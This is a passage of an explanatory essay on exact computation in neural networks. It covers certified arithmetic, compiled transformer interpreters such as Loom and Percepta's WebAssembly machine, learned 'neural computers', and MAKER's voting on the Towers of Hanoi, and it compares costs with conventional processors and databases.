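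The case for Sketchpad depends on the certificate, because a perfect score on 220 problems is weak evidence by itself. The 95% upper bound on Sketchpad's error rate is still about 1.4%, which is also the share of problems that GPT-6.1 Sol got wrong.

### Word problems

Mohsenvand also trained a version of Sketchpad that holds conversations and sends calculations to the sheet. In one test, it wrote the right calculation for 92.8% of the word problems. The sheet would also carry out the other calculations exactly, even though they were the wrong ones for the problems.

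On 1,069 new school word problems, this version scored 49.1%, compared with 54.9% for the original Qwen model, so adding a perfect calculator made the model worse at them. It did worse both where it used the sheet and where it answered directly, which Mohsenvand attributes to weaker reasoning over several steps. An earlier test on 250 problems showed a loss of 1.6 points, but four previous versions had already been tested on those problems, so picking the best one may have made the loss look smaller. Software can switch off the extra weights, which restores the original model exactly, but then the model can't use the sheet's arithmetic.

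### Is the sheet a tool?

In Sketchpad, the network produces every digit of the result, whereas in an ordinary tool call the calculator does. Sketchpad's runtime only copies and places the digits, so the network uses the sheet as a person uses paper to work out a sum. The network has therefore absorbed arithmetic, if we judge by what does the adding at run time.

In Mohsenvand's system, a few hundred lines of classical code handle the procedure around the arithmetic. They lay out the numbers, move from cell to cell and control the main loop of a division. The pointer tool that Malach and colleagues used left more of the procedure to the network, which chose where to look as well as what to write, but their system has no certificate. Mohsenvand could list every possible view only because the network stores nothing between steps, so anything the calculation needs later must be stored on the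 sheet or in the runtime.

The certificate also makes the network replaceable, because it establishes that the network behaves exactly like a table with 2,446 rows, and a short program could look up the same rows. In the word-problem tests, Mohsenvand replaced the network with ordinary integer arithmetic, since the theorem guarantees the same results. The substitution also saves time, because the network would need almost six seconds on a laptop to multiply 74,829 by 6,153, according to the timing formula in *Sketchpad*.

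## Running programs and whole computers inside a network

Sketchpad leaves the control of a calculation to a conventional program. Other researchers have moved that control into the network as well, so that the network runs whole programs. Some calculate the weights from a known design. Others train a network on recordings of a computer's screen to see how much of the computer's behaviour it can learn.

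### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time, so a longer input gets more computation but no more sequential steps. Some problems seem to need those extra steps, such as working out whether a driver can get from one junction to another along one-way streets. The obvious method is to follow the streets one after another, and the route can be any length.

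William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others have proved that a network whose numbers have limited precision can compute in a single pass only what a class of circuits called TC⁰ can compute. These circuits can grow wider as the input grows, but not deeper, and their gates can test whether at least a set number of their inputs are on. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no such circuits can solve the street problem at every size.

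TC⁰ includes parity, which is whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a transformer to fail at it. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on up to 65,536 examples of parity. The models failed as the lists grew and could not fit even their training examples, which suggests that the difficulty lies in finding the right weights. A plausible explanation is that changing any digit changes the answer. According to one theory, this makes the network's output equally sensitive to small changes in its weights, so the weights that work lie in small, isolated regions that gradual adjustment rarely reaches.

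Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against experiments on 19 tasks. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. An "easy" prediction usually rests on weights that someone worked out by hand, and training may not produce them. Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment was similar.

### More steps, and a loop

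A chain of thought removes the limit on sequential steps, since the network makes another pass for every token it writes. With enough tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the simple imaginary device theorists use to define what is computable. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of tokens grows polynomially with the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

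Turing machines are an inefficient way to run ordinary software, however. They keep their data on a tape and have to move along it one cell at a time to reach a distant number. A program that takes t steps on an ordinary computer can therefore take about t² steps on a Turing machine, and a transformer that copies the machine needs a token for each one. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, showed how a transformer can imitate the ordinary computer directly. With an input of length n, the number of tokens grows in proportion to

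t × log²(n + t)

For a program of a million steps and a short input, the second factor is about 400, compared with a million for the Turing machine method (ignoring constant factors). The proof for written tokens needs a network that gets slightly wider as the computation gets longer. The width can stay fixed if the network has a recurrent layer, which carries information from one position to the next, or if it reasons in lists of numbers instead of tokens.

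Giannou and colleagues' looped transformer of 2023 takes its own output as its next input, without writing any tokens. The computer it emulates has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which contains three addresses, a, b and c. The machine subtracts the number at a from the number at b, stores the result at b, and jumps to instruction c if the result is zero or less. This instruction is enough to build any program. To add x to y, for example, a program subtracts x from a cell holding zero, which gives −x, and then subtracts that cell from y.

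Giannou and colleagues needed ten layers for this one instruction. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 instructions into eight layers by turning all of them into subtractions. Copying a number becomes subtracting zero from it, and adding a number becomes subtracting its negative. The computer's entire state is a grid of numbers with 1,024 columns, most of which hold one instruction or one number in memory. Each pass through the layers carries out one instruction. The first layer uses attention to find the column whose position matches the program counter, which tracks the program's current position. Later layers fetch the numbers, subtract, store the result and choose the next instruction. The last layer returns every stored bit to exactly +1 or −1, so rounding errors can't build up from one instruction to the next.

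Networks normally produce smooth, approximate outputs, but a simple trick makes them exact. The layers contain units that replace negative numbers with zero. For any whole number t,

max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t) = 1 if t ≥ 0, and 0 if t < 0

so two such units make a perfect yes-or-no test. Six of them produce one bit of a subtraction. Turkcan proved that the subtraction is correct for whole numbers of any fixed size, and also checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

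Loom comes with a compiler for a small part of C. Turkcan has used Loom to run a Sudoku solver, the game Snake and a simple shooting game. The usual configuration has room for 928 instructions and 64 numbers between −128 and 127, so most real programs would not fit.

### Percepta's computer

The network that Percepta announced in March 2026 can run much longer programs because it writes its state out as tokens instead of holding it in a fixed grid. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a standard transformer with seven layers that represents each token as a list of 36 numbers. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a set of low-level instructions that compilers can produce from C. The program to run is part of the input.

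An ordinary computer overwrites its memory as it works. A transformer can't change tokens it has already written, so Percepta's network keeps a record of the computation, called a trace, that only grows. It is like doing a calculation in a notebook without ever rubbing anything out. For 3 + 5, the trace contains these steps:

| Instruction | Value written | Change in stack depth | Depth afterwards |
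|---|---|---|---|
| push 3 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| push 5 | 5 | +1 | 2 |
| add | 8 | −1 | 1 |

The stack is a pile of numbers held for later use. Addition removes the top two numbers and puts their sum back on top.

To add, the network must first compute the stack's depth from the recorded changes. An attention head that weights every earlier step equally returns the average change, and multiplying by the number of steps gives the total. After the two pushes, the average is 1 over two steps, so the depth is 2. The network finds its place in the program the same way. Other heads then look up the values at depths 2 and 1, which are 5 and 3, and the network writes 8. No instruction takes more than five tokens.

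### Finding a number in memory

The lookups are the cleverest part. Each earlier position has a key, and attention scores it by multiplying the key and the query number by number and adding up the results. Percepta's keys and queries contain only two numbers each. When the network stores a value at address j, the key is (2j, −j²). To read address i, it uses the query (i, 1). The score is then

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

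The first term on the right is the same for every key. The second is zero when j equals i and at least 1 otherwise, so the right address always wins by at least 1. If the network wants address 5, for instance, the scores for addresses 3 to 7 are 21, 24, 25, 24 and 21. The head takes the value with the highest score, where ordinary attention would blend several. (An online copy of the article gives the key as (2j, j²), without the minus sign. That can't be right, because the score would keep growing with j and every lookup would return the highest address.)

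Programs often store a new value at an old address, which leaves several keys at the same point, and the network must choose the newest. One solution is to add a small bonus to each key, larger for newer keys but always below 1, so that it breaks ties without letting a wrong address outscore the right one. Rounding also limits the size of the memory. The common 32-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number only up to 2²⁴, which i² reaches at address 4,096. Beyond that point, a difference of 1 between two scores can disappear, so a larger memory needs a more precise format or different keys.

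Ordinary attention computes a score for every key, so the millionth token requires a million scores per head. Keys made of only two numbers allow a faster search. Each key is a point on a plane, the query is a direction, and the highest-scoring key is the point furthest in that direction. This point is always a corner of the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. Along the relevant part of the hull, the score rises to a single peak and then falls, so the software can compare two neighbouring corners, discard the corners on the lower-scoring side, and repeat. It finds the best of a million points in about 20 rounds.

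That search is classical software that engineers wrote by hand, and it runs alongside the network. Percepta's transformer therefore depends on a conventional algorithm to run long programs at a practical speed.

### Sudoku and an outside replication

To demonstrate the system, Percepta compiled a Sudoku solver and ran it in the transformer. It solved every puzzle in the benchmarks Percepta used, and took less than three minutes on a famously hard one by the Finnish mathematician Arto Inkala. An ordinary processor would run the same solver much faster. Neural networks trained to solve Sudoku often do well on easy puzzles and fail on hard ones. Tzamos states that if the compiled solver is correct, the transformer is guaranteed to execute it correctly on every puzzle. This is true as long as the weights carry out every WebAssembly instruction correctly and rounding never changes a lookup. The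 solved puzzles are good evidence that both conditions hold, but not proof.

Early readers complained that the announcement came without code or weights and made few comparisons with other methods. Some could not tell whether Percepta had trained anything. But by 25 March, Percepta had published code on GitHub that compiles programs into transformer weights and includes the fast lookup.

Oskar Austegard, a software architect with no background in machine learning research, had an AI system rebuild the design from Percepta's description alone. The rebuild took a day and a half, according to *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a post on austegard.com. The rebuilt version had 12 instructions and 964 calculated weights. On every test program, including one for Fibonacci numbers, it produced exactly the same trace as a conventional interpreter. It has since grown to 55 instructions and run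 for more than a million steps, according to the project page, *llm as computer*.

Austegard and the AI system also tried training a network to do the same job, which Percepta had not suggested. The trained network learned to fetch both numbers from the stack perfectly, but it struggled to add them. When training began with easier examples, the network got 39 out of 50 traces completely right. When they went back to calculating the weights, the network worked immediately. The design can therefore represent an interpreter that their training procedure didn't find. The experiment was small and used little computing power, so it doesn't show what a large training run could do.

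### Computers learned from recordings

A compiled interpreter starts from a complete account of what each instruction should do. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, start from the other end. Their group, from Meta and the Saudi university KAUST, wants a network to become the running computer, with its program state, memory and display all inside, and to learn this from examples of use. At each moment, the network updates an internal state h from the current screen x and the user's action u, and then generates the next screen:

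hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, uₜ)

xₜ₊₁ ~ G(hₜ)

F and G are parts of the network, and the symbol ~ means that the new screen is a random draw from the possibilities that G considers likely. The long-term goal is a "completely neural computer", which has to meet four conditions:

1. It is Turing complete, so it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory.
2. It is universally programmable, so users can give it any program.
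3. It behaves consistently unless someone explicitly reprograms it.
4. It has the advantages in architecture and programming that neural computers are meant to have over conventional ones.

Conventional computers meet the third condition almost automatically, because using a spreadsheet program doesn't rewrite the program. The condition is much harder for a neural computer to meet, because everything the user does changes the same internal state that holds the programs. The network therefore has to learn which actions should change its behaviour.

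Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge that their prototypes are a long way from this goal. They trained Wan2.1, a video-generation model, to generate video of computer screens. For the terminal, the text window in which users type commands, they had about 1,100 hours of public recordings and roughly 128,000 shorter sessions recorded from scripts. For the desktop, they recorded 1,400 hours of random mouse movements and typing, and 110 hours of Anthropic's Claude carrying out tasks. Claude's recordings were more useful than the much larger random set.

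The researchers tested the prototypes by giving them an opening screen and either a description or a recorded series of actions, then comparing the generated video with what really happened. Nobody used the prototypes as computers during the tests. On the scripted terminal sessions, character accuracy reached 0.54 out of 1, and 31% of lines were exactly right. The desktop version put the cursor in the right place 98.7% of the time, but only after the researchers added training images showing exactly where it should be. This is a good result for a part of the interface that follows a simple visible rule.

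The prototype did much worse at arithmetic, getting only 4% of 100 basic problems right when they were typed into the terminal. The original Wan2.1 got none, Google's Veo 3.1 got 2% and OpenAI's Sora 2 got 71%. Zhuge and colleagues don't know why Sora 2 did so well, but one possibility is that a language model worked out the answers before the video model drew them.

They then rewrote the prompts for their own prototype, and its score rose from 4% to 83% with no change to the weights. They don't count this as evidence that the network can do arithmetic, because a rewritten prompt can contain strong hints or even an answer that another system has calculated. About half of the arithmetic descriptions used in training had also included the correct answer, so the network had learned to draw a number it was given, but something else had to calculate it.

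### Generated desktops

*NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already used neural networks to generate a desktop, and Zhuge and colleagues based part of their data collection on it. A recurrent network keeps track of what the computer is doing, and an image generator draws the screen. The system learned from recordings of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in which either the clicks were random or an AI agent used the machine realistically. It followed mouse movements accurately, and it reliably predicted changes such as an application opening.

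Rivard and colleagues also used artificial recordings to teach NeuralOS to simulate Doom, a shooting game that had never been installed on the machine. This suggests that designers could one day create an application by showing what it should look like in use. Turkcan's shooting game also runs in a transformer, but it began as a C program, and the compiled weights carry out its 531 instructions exactly. If the program subtracts one bullet for every shot, the count will still be right after a thousand shots. In a generated Doom, the network predicts the count as part of the picture, with no explicit rule to keep it right.

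In a less radical approach, a language model produces structured updates to the interface, as in Anthropic's Imagine with Claude in 2025. Conventional software can then draw the letters and buttons, which keeps the text legible. The network still determines what happens after a click, and it can get that wrong.

These systems are the closest so far to the device Karpathy imagined, which would generate a new screen for each moment. They reproduce a computer's display better than they compute. Training on screen recordings probably explains much of this, since a recording of a calculator shows the buttons and the answer but not the steps between. Many procedures would produce the same recordings, and a network can score well by copying what such screens usually look like.

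### When training does find an interpreter

However, learned weights can be exact. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks that recovered exact procedures, including one for running other programs. At each step, a network reads the symbol in one cell of a grid, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. The grid can grow as large as necessary. The networks learned from recordings of a hand-designed expert doing the same task. These recordings showed every symbol the expert read or wrote and every move it made, but not its internal state.

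The simplest of these networks is unusually easy to analyse. Its internal state is a list of numbers h, and each symbol x has its own table of weights A[x]. Reading a symbol changes the state by a single multiplication:

hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁

Two more sets of weights turn the old state into scores for what to write and where to move, and the network picks the option with the highest score.

One network, with 4,335 weights, learned to work as a universal interpreter, reading a description of any Turing machine from the grid and running it. It trained on 75 recordings of five programs with inputs of at most five symbols. It then handled inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested, and ran five programs that were not in its training data. Another network trained on 250 recordings of decimal addition with numbers of up to three digits and then added numbers with 5,000 digits.

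Papazov and colleagues went beyond these success rates by extracting a finite table of rules from the trained networks and proving that it does exactly what the expert does, for every program and input length. In one version, they only had to replace each set of probabilities with its most likely option. The proof for the networks themselves needs further assumptions about numerical stability, which the researchers supported with tests. The guarantee is therefore strongest for the extracted table, which a conventional program could run.

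The method also depends on having an expert to copy. The network recovered the universal interpreter, with its 15 internal states, from a demonstration, but someone had already designed it. Even so, most learned systems have not managed as much. One theoretical reason the demonstrations mattered is that no learning method can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone, as the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. Recordings of each step avoid this obstacle, at least in principle. Screen recordings fall in between, because they show more than the final answer but leave out most of the computer's work.

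### Compiled parts in a trained model

Supporters of compiled weights would build a computer into a network directly instead of relying on training to find one. Tzamos suggests putting a compiled interpreter inside a trained language model. The trained part would turn the request into a plan for the calculation, and the compiled part would carry it out. Turkcan suggests a similar design for safety. A network that monitors a street could contain compiled layers that enforce traffic rules and protect areas where pedestrians walk, so that those rules would not depend on what the network learned from data.

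Sah's compiled adder and the processor compiled into a Qwen model were first steps in this direction. A language model can also repair another network by editing its weights directly. Researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could do this, and Kundu (2026) then tried it with Claude Opus 5.5 in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. One of the networks controlled a simulated car that never managed to climb a hill. Claude read the network's 4,547 weights as text and changed some of them, and the car then climbed the hill in all 1,024 test runs. A similar repair to a network that left a lunar lander hovering raised its success rate from 0% to 85.6%. Each repaired network used a standard textbook control method, so Claude seems to have put a known procedure into a new form, much as a compiler does.

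A built-in interpreter is attractive mainly because calculations can stay inside the network. Tzamos points out that every step appears in the trace, whereas a tool may return only an answer. Austegard adds that developers could train the whole system together, which is harder with an outside tool. But Percepta's fast lookups make such training harder because they select only the highest-scoring value. A small change in the scores usually doesn't change which value is selected, so the training procedure can't tell how to improve the choice. Tzamos proposes blending the few highest-scoring values instead, but blending memory cells makes the lookup inexact unless one score is far above the rest.

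Training that adjusts all the weights to improve the average result could also damage the compiled interpreter, because nothing in that process protects it. Engineers would have to freeze the interpreter's weights or check them again afterwards.

Even an undamaged interpreter, like an outside calculator, can't correct a misread input. In Turkcan's example, a compiled rule to stop for pedestrians works only if the trained part of the network has detected the pedestrian.

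## What a correct answer costs

Compiled interpreters and certified arithmetic show that a network can calculate exactly. An ordinary processor does the same calculations at far lower cost, though the size of the gap depends on assumptions about hardware and prices. These comparisons are rough estimates, but the gaps are so wide that a tenfold error seldom changes the conclusion.

### One addition

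To produce a token, a network multiplies each weight it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations per weight. Many large models use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, for any given token. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, plus some for attention, which grow with the length of the text. By comparison, an ordinary processor adds two 64-bit whole numbers with one instruction.

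The gap in energy is smaller, because AI chips use very little energy per operation. Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip from 2022, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and 700 watts, which works out to 0.14 joules per token. (Newer chips are more efficient, but chips also run well below their rated speed when generating text, because they spend much of the time waiting for weights from memory.) If a processor core uses five watts and runs five billion instructions a second, each instruction takes a billionth of a joule, so one token uses as much energy as 140 million instructions.

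Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price of Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a retailer already has its prices in digital form, and asking the model to add up one receipt takes 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens. Each receipt would cost 1.2 cents, so a million receipts a day would cost $12,000. Suppose a conventional program uses a million instructions per receipt, nearly all of them to receive and store the data. One core would process the day's receipts in 200 seconds. If the core rents for five cents an hour, that would cost less than a third of a cent.

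Electricity is probably a small part of the model's price. Even at ten times the energy per token estimated above, 200 tokens would use less than a thousandth of a cent's worth of electricity. Most of the price has to cover chips, buildings, research and profit, so it could fall substantially.

### One instruction inside a transformer

Percepta's compiled computer is a fairer comparison because it is tiny and runs on an ordinary processor. Tzamos gives its speed as more than 30,000 tokens a second, with at most five tokens per instruction. In the worst case, that is about 6,000 instructions a second, compared with five billion on an ordinary core. At that rate, a program that normally takes one second would take nearly ten days. The hard Sudoku took almost three minutes, which at 30,000 tokens a second is about five million tokens, or between one and five million instructions. An ordinary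 core runs that many in about a millisecond.

Judging by its published dimensions, Percepta's network has about 64,000 weights in its seven layers, less than a millionth as many as the 100-billion-parameter model. It still needs roughly 130,000 operations per token if it multiplies by every weight, and up to five times that per instruction.

Austegard's rebuilt version is much faster. Its project page, *llm as computer*, reports 67 to 126 million steps a second for a version written in Mojo, a language designed for speed, and two to three million for one in Python. At 100 million steps a second, a core has time for only about 50 machine instructions per step. That is too few to multiply by all the network's weights, so the Mojo version probably skips most of that arithmetic. Many compiled weights are zero, and skipping them doesn't change the answer. But the more of the network the software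 skips, the more it resembles an ordinary interpreter.

### Paying for reliability

A wrong answer takes as much work to produce as a right one. If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, a thousand steps all come out right about 37% of the time. If someone can recognise a failed run and start again, a correct result takes 2.7 runs on average. Ten thousand steps would take about 22,000 runs, so repeating the whole task soon becomes impractical as tasks get longer.

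It is much cheaper to repeat each step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that asks a model the same small question several times. It accepts an answer once that answer has k more votes than any other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with each other. The odds of accepting the right answer are then

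P(right) / P(wrong) = (p / (1 − p))ᵏ

If you swap the right and wrong votes in any series where the right answer wins, you get a series where the wrong answer wins. The original series has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one, where p is the chance that any one vote is right.

With p at 99.9%, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by 999. For a task with 1,048,575 steps, this gives:

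| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting stays practical on very long tasks. It works best when each vote covers the smallest possible step. If each vote covers a long series of moves, correct votes become rare, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of moves per vote.

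Conventional computers rely on error correction too, as the same paper points out, because stray particles occasionally flip bits in memory. To correct a flipped bit, memory typically stores eight extra bits for every 64, whereas MAKER has to produce every answer at least three times.

### A million moves

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, the company behind most of the work, reports that earlier reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

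The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each request gave it the positions of the disks, the previous move, and a rule for choosing the next move: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, unless it has just moved, in which case make the only legal move with another disk. The model returned the move and the new positions. MAKER discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. Past about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten.

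Voting fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, but in the full run one step needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues quote for that step, the model mistook the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one on top. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, extra votes make the system more likely to choose the wrong one.

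The run was expensive for a puzzle. With at least three answers per step, the model wrote more than three million. The shortest in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, and even at that length the total is over 800 million. At OpenAI's list price for the model, $1.60 per million output tokens, that is about $1,300 before the cost of reading the prompts, so the full bill was probably a few thousand dollars. The same output would cost about $32,000 at Fable 5.2's price. This Python program prints the same kind of solution:

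```
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print(n, start, goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)

hanoi(20, 0, 2, 1)
```

A recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top. If it works for n − 1 disks, it works for n, so it is correct for any number of disks. On a laptop it takes on the order of a second.

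Meyerson and colleagues accept that code can solve the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to study whether models can carry out a very long series of steps, and the experiment shows that they can when they are given the procedure. The approach would be more valuable for long tasks whose steps no one knows how to program. In a preliminary test, the same model also broke multiplication problems into steps itself. With voting, it correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers.

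### Right every time

Many errors occur in tasks that no available program can do with little compute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. Each family began with a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries.

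The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated runs and close variants, the average fell to 86%, and the best model scored 92.4%. The five models could solve every family of questions at least some of the time, but not reliably.

This matters for automation because a business that runs a task unattended needs to know how often the model will fail, not whether it can sometimes succeed. But 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, where extra reasoning also helped much less than it did with text. A calculator can't count the mugs in an image, so the alternative to an unreliable network for these tasks is usually a person or a better network. The results are therefore weak evidence for keeping classical software.

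### When it pays to write a program

A program that a model writes once becomes cheaper than asking the model each time after N uses, where

N = cost of writing and testing the program / (cost of a model's answer − cost of running the program)

For the shop's receipts, the saving is almost the full 1.2 cents per use. A short script with tests might take 5,000 output tokens, or 20 cents. For serious software, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change is good enough for a real open-source project. The model was set to High effort, where effort is a setting that controls how much work it does. Its reported score, at a higher setting, was 49.1%, so a successful change probably costs around $14.

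| What the program costs | Uses before it is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 20 cents (a short script with tests) | 17 |
| $14 (a successful change to real software) | about 1,200 |
| $74 (the same, with an hour of human review at $60) | about 6,200 |

A retailer with a million receipts a day would recover even the $74 in nine minutes, while a café with 20 a day would need most of a year.

The model's mistakes strengthen the case for the program. If one in a thousand of the model's answers is wrong and each error costs $20 to fix, errors add an average of two cents per use, which is more than the tokens cost. The program then pays for itself after about 440 uses instead of 1,200. Programs also have bugs and need maintenance, though, which adds to their cost.

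The price of a token is also a poor guide to the price of an answer. Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2 but averaged $12.82 per FrontierCode task at maximum effort, while Fable reached nearly the same score for $6.72. At its maximum setting, Fable averaged $44.70 per task and did worse than at the next setting down.

### Where the network is cheaper

Many questions come up only once. Spending 20 cents on a program to replace a single 1.2-cent answer makes no sense unless the question needs a lot of computation. The Towers of Hanoi is one such question, and GPT-5.5's average cost on MathConstraint's puzzles fell by almost half when it could write code for each one. Whether a program is worth writing therefore depends on how many steps the task takes as well as how often people will repeat it.

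Calling an existing tool also takes time. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) cites a measured speed of 98 tokens a second for the model. At that speed, a 40-token request to a calculator would take 0.4 seconds to write and cost 0.16 cents, and the model would then have to wait for the result. Calling the calculator to add 7 and 8 is wasteful, because the model could write "15" in a hundredth of a second and current models get such sums right almost every time. A tool becomes worthwhile when the model would otherwise have to write out a long calculation, or when even a rare error is unacceptable.

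Networks may also account for most of the spending in systems where processors still do all the exact work. Suppose the retailer spends one cent per photographed receipt to have a network read it, and then a program adds the prices. By the estimates above, well over 99.999% of the spending goes to the network.

### Why cheaper chips are not enough

Token prices are falling. In June, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, so Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper five months later. But lower token prices make both writing programs and answering questions cheaper. If the same model does both, and the program costs almost nothing to run, the price cancels out of the break-even formula. The short script breaks even after 17 uses whether tokens cost $40 or $0.40 per million.

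The cost of human labour doesn't cancel out of the comparison. If token prices fell to a tenth of what they are now and an hour of review still cost $60, the break-even point in the table's last row would rise from about 6,200 uses to 51,000. The café would then take seven years to reach it. Cheaper tokens therefore favour the network over software that would be rarely used and need a person's attention, as long as no one has to check the network's answers too.

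For heavily used exact work, the obstacle is the number of operations a neural network needs per answer. Closing a 140-million-fold energy gap would take 27 halvings of the energy per token, even if ordinary processors never improved. Advances in manufacturing usually help both ordinary processors and the chips that run networks. A network could catch up by using far fewer operations per answer, which would mean making it smaller, using fewer tokens or skipping most of the weights. Taken far enough, those savings turn the network back into something close to a program, as in the fast version of Austegard's computer.

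But people could stop caring about the gap even if it never closes. Python programs often run tens of times slower than the same programs in C, and programmers use Python anyway because their own time costs more than the processor's. For the same reason, people could choose a network that answers for a hundredth of a cent over classical software wherever they ask few questions and an occasional mistake does little harm.

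## Can weights replace a database?

A bank reads its customers' records constantly, and a wrong balance does real harm. Banks keep these records in a database, a program that stores data and answers precise requests about it. Databases typically make five promises:

- A request for account 4471 returns the stored balance, or an error if no such account exists.
- Once the database confirms a change, later requests return the new value.
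- A deleted record stops appearing in answers.
- Each user can read or change only what the bank permits.
- A group of changes, called a transaction, happens completely or not at all.

In practice there are some exceptions. For example, backups may keep a deleted record for weeks, and a copy in another city may lag by a second. But engineers can say in advance what the exceptions are.

### A bank transfer

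Suppose Alice sends Bob £100. The database has to subtract £100 from her balance and add it to his. If the power fails between the two steps, £100 disappears. To prevent this, the database first writes both changes to a log on disk, followed by a marker that commits the transaction. After a crash, it completes any transfer that has the marker and undoes any that doesn't.

The database also has to stop simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other. If two cash machines both read Alice's balance as £500 and each pays out £400, Alice has withdrawn £300 too much. The database can lock the balance until the first withdrawal is finished.

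A database can guarantee that a bank transfer changes both balances or neither, but a neural network's weights offer no such guarantee. Training changes what a network knows by slightly adjusting huge numbers of weights, and no single weight holds an account's balance. An engineer could train a copy of the network on the new balances, test it, and switch to it only if both were right. That would make the change all or nothing, but ordinary software would perform the switch, and every transfer would need a training run. The test would also have to cover all the other accounts, since training might have altered those too.

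Permissions are also a problem, as Zaharia and colleagues pointed out. A company could train a separate model for each set of permissions, but 20 permissions granted independently make more than a million possible sets.

### How many facts fit

A model can retrieve data exactly only if it has enough capacity to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of fictional people, with details such as birth dates and employers. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models held about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, compared with 1 bit after 100 times.

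When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced that drop to a factor of two.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how much a model's predictions would help compress its training data, and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. This total includes partial memories of strings the model couldn't reproduce exactly. A similar test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per parameter.

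A one-terabyte table contains 8 × 10¹² bits. If it can't be compressed, these figures imply the following sizes:

| What the figure measures | Bits per parameter | Parameters for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Facts a model can recall after 1,000 exposures | 2 | 4 trillion |
| The same after 100 exposures | 1 | 8 trillion |
| Total memory of random strings | 3.6 | 2.2 trillion |
| Total memory of random labels | 0.8 | 10 trillion |

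The first row is the most relevant to a database, because it measures facts that a model can recall when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li found that weights stored in 8 bits each keep this capacity, so the network would take up four terabytes, four times as much as the table. Training would be a bigger problem than storage. At four bytes per token, 1,000 exposures come to 2.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 6 × 10²⁷ operations in total, which would take one H100 chip about 190,000 years at its rated speed. A solid-state disk can copy the one-terabyte table in about half an hour.

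Real tables usually compress well, so a network would need fewer parameters to store them. If the table shrinks to a quarter of its size, a trillion parameters would be enough, and some public models are already larger.

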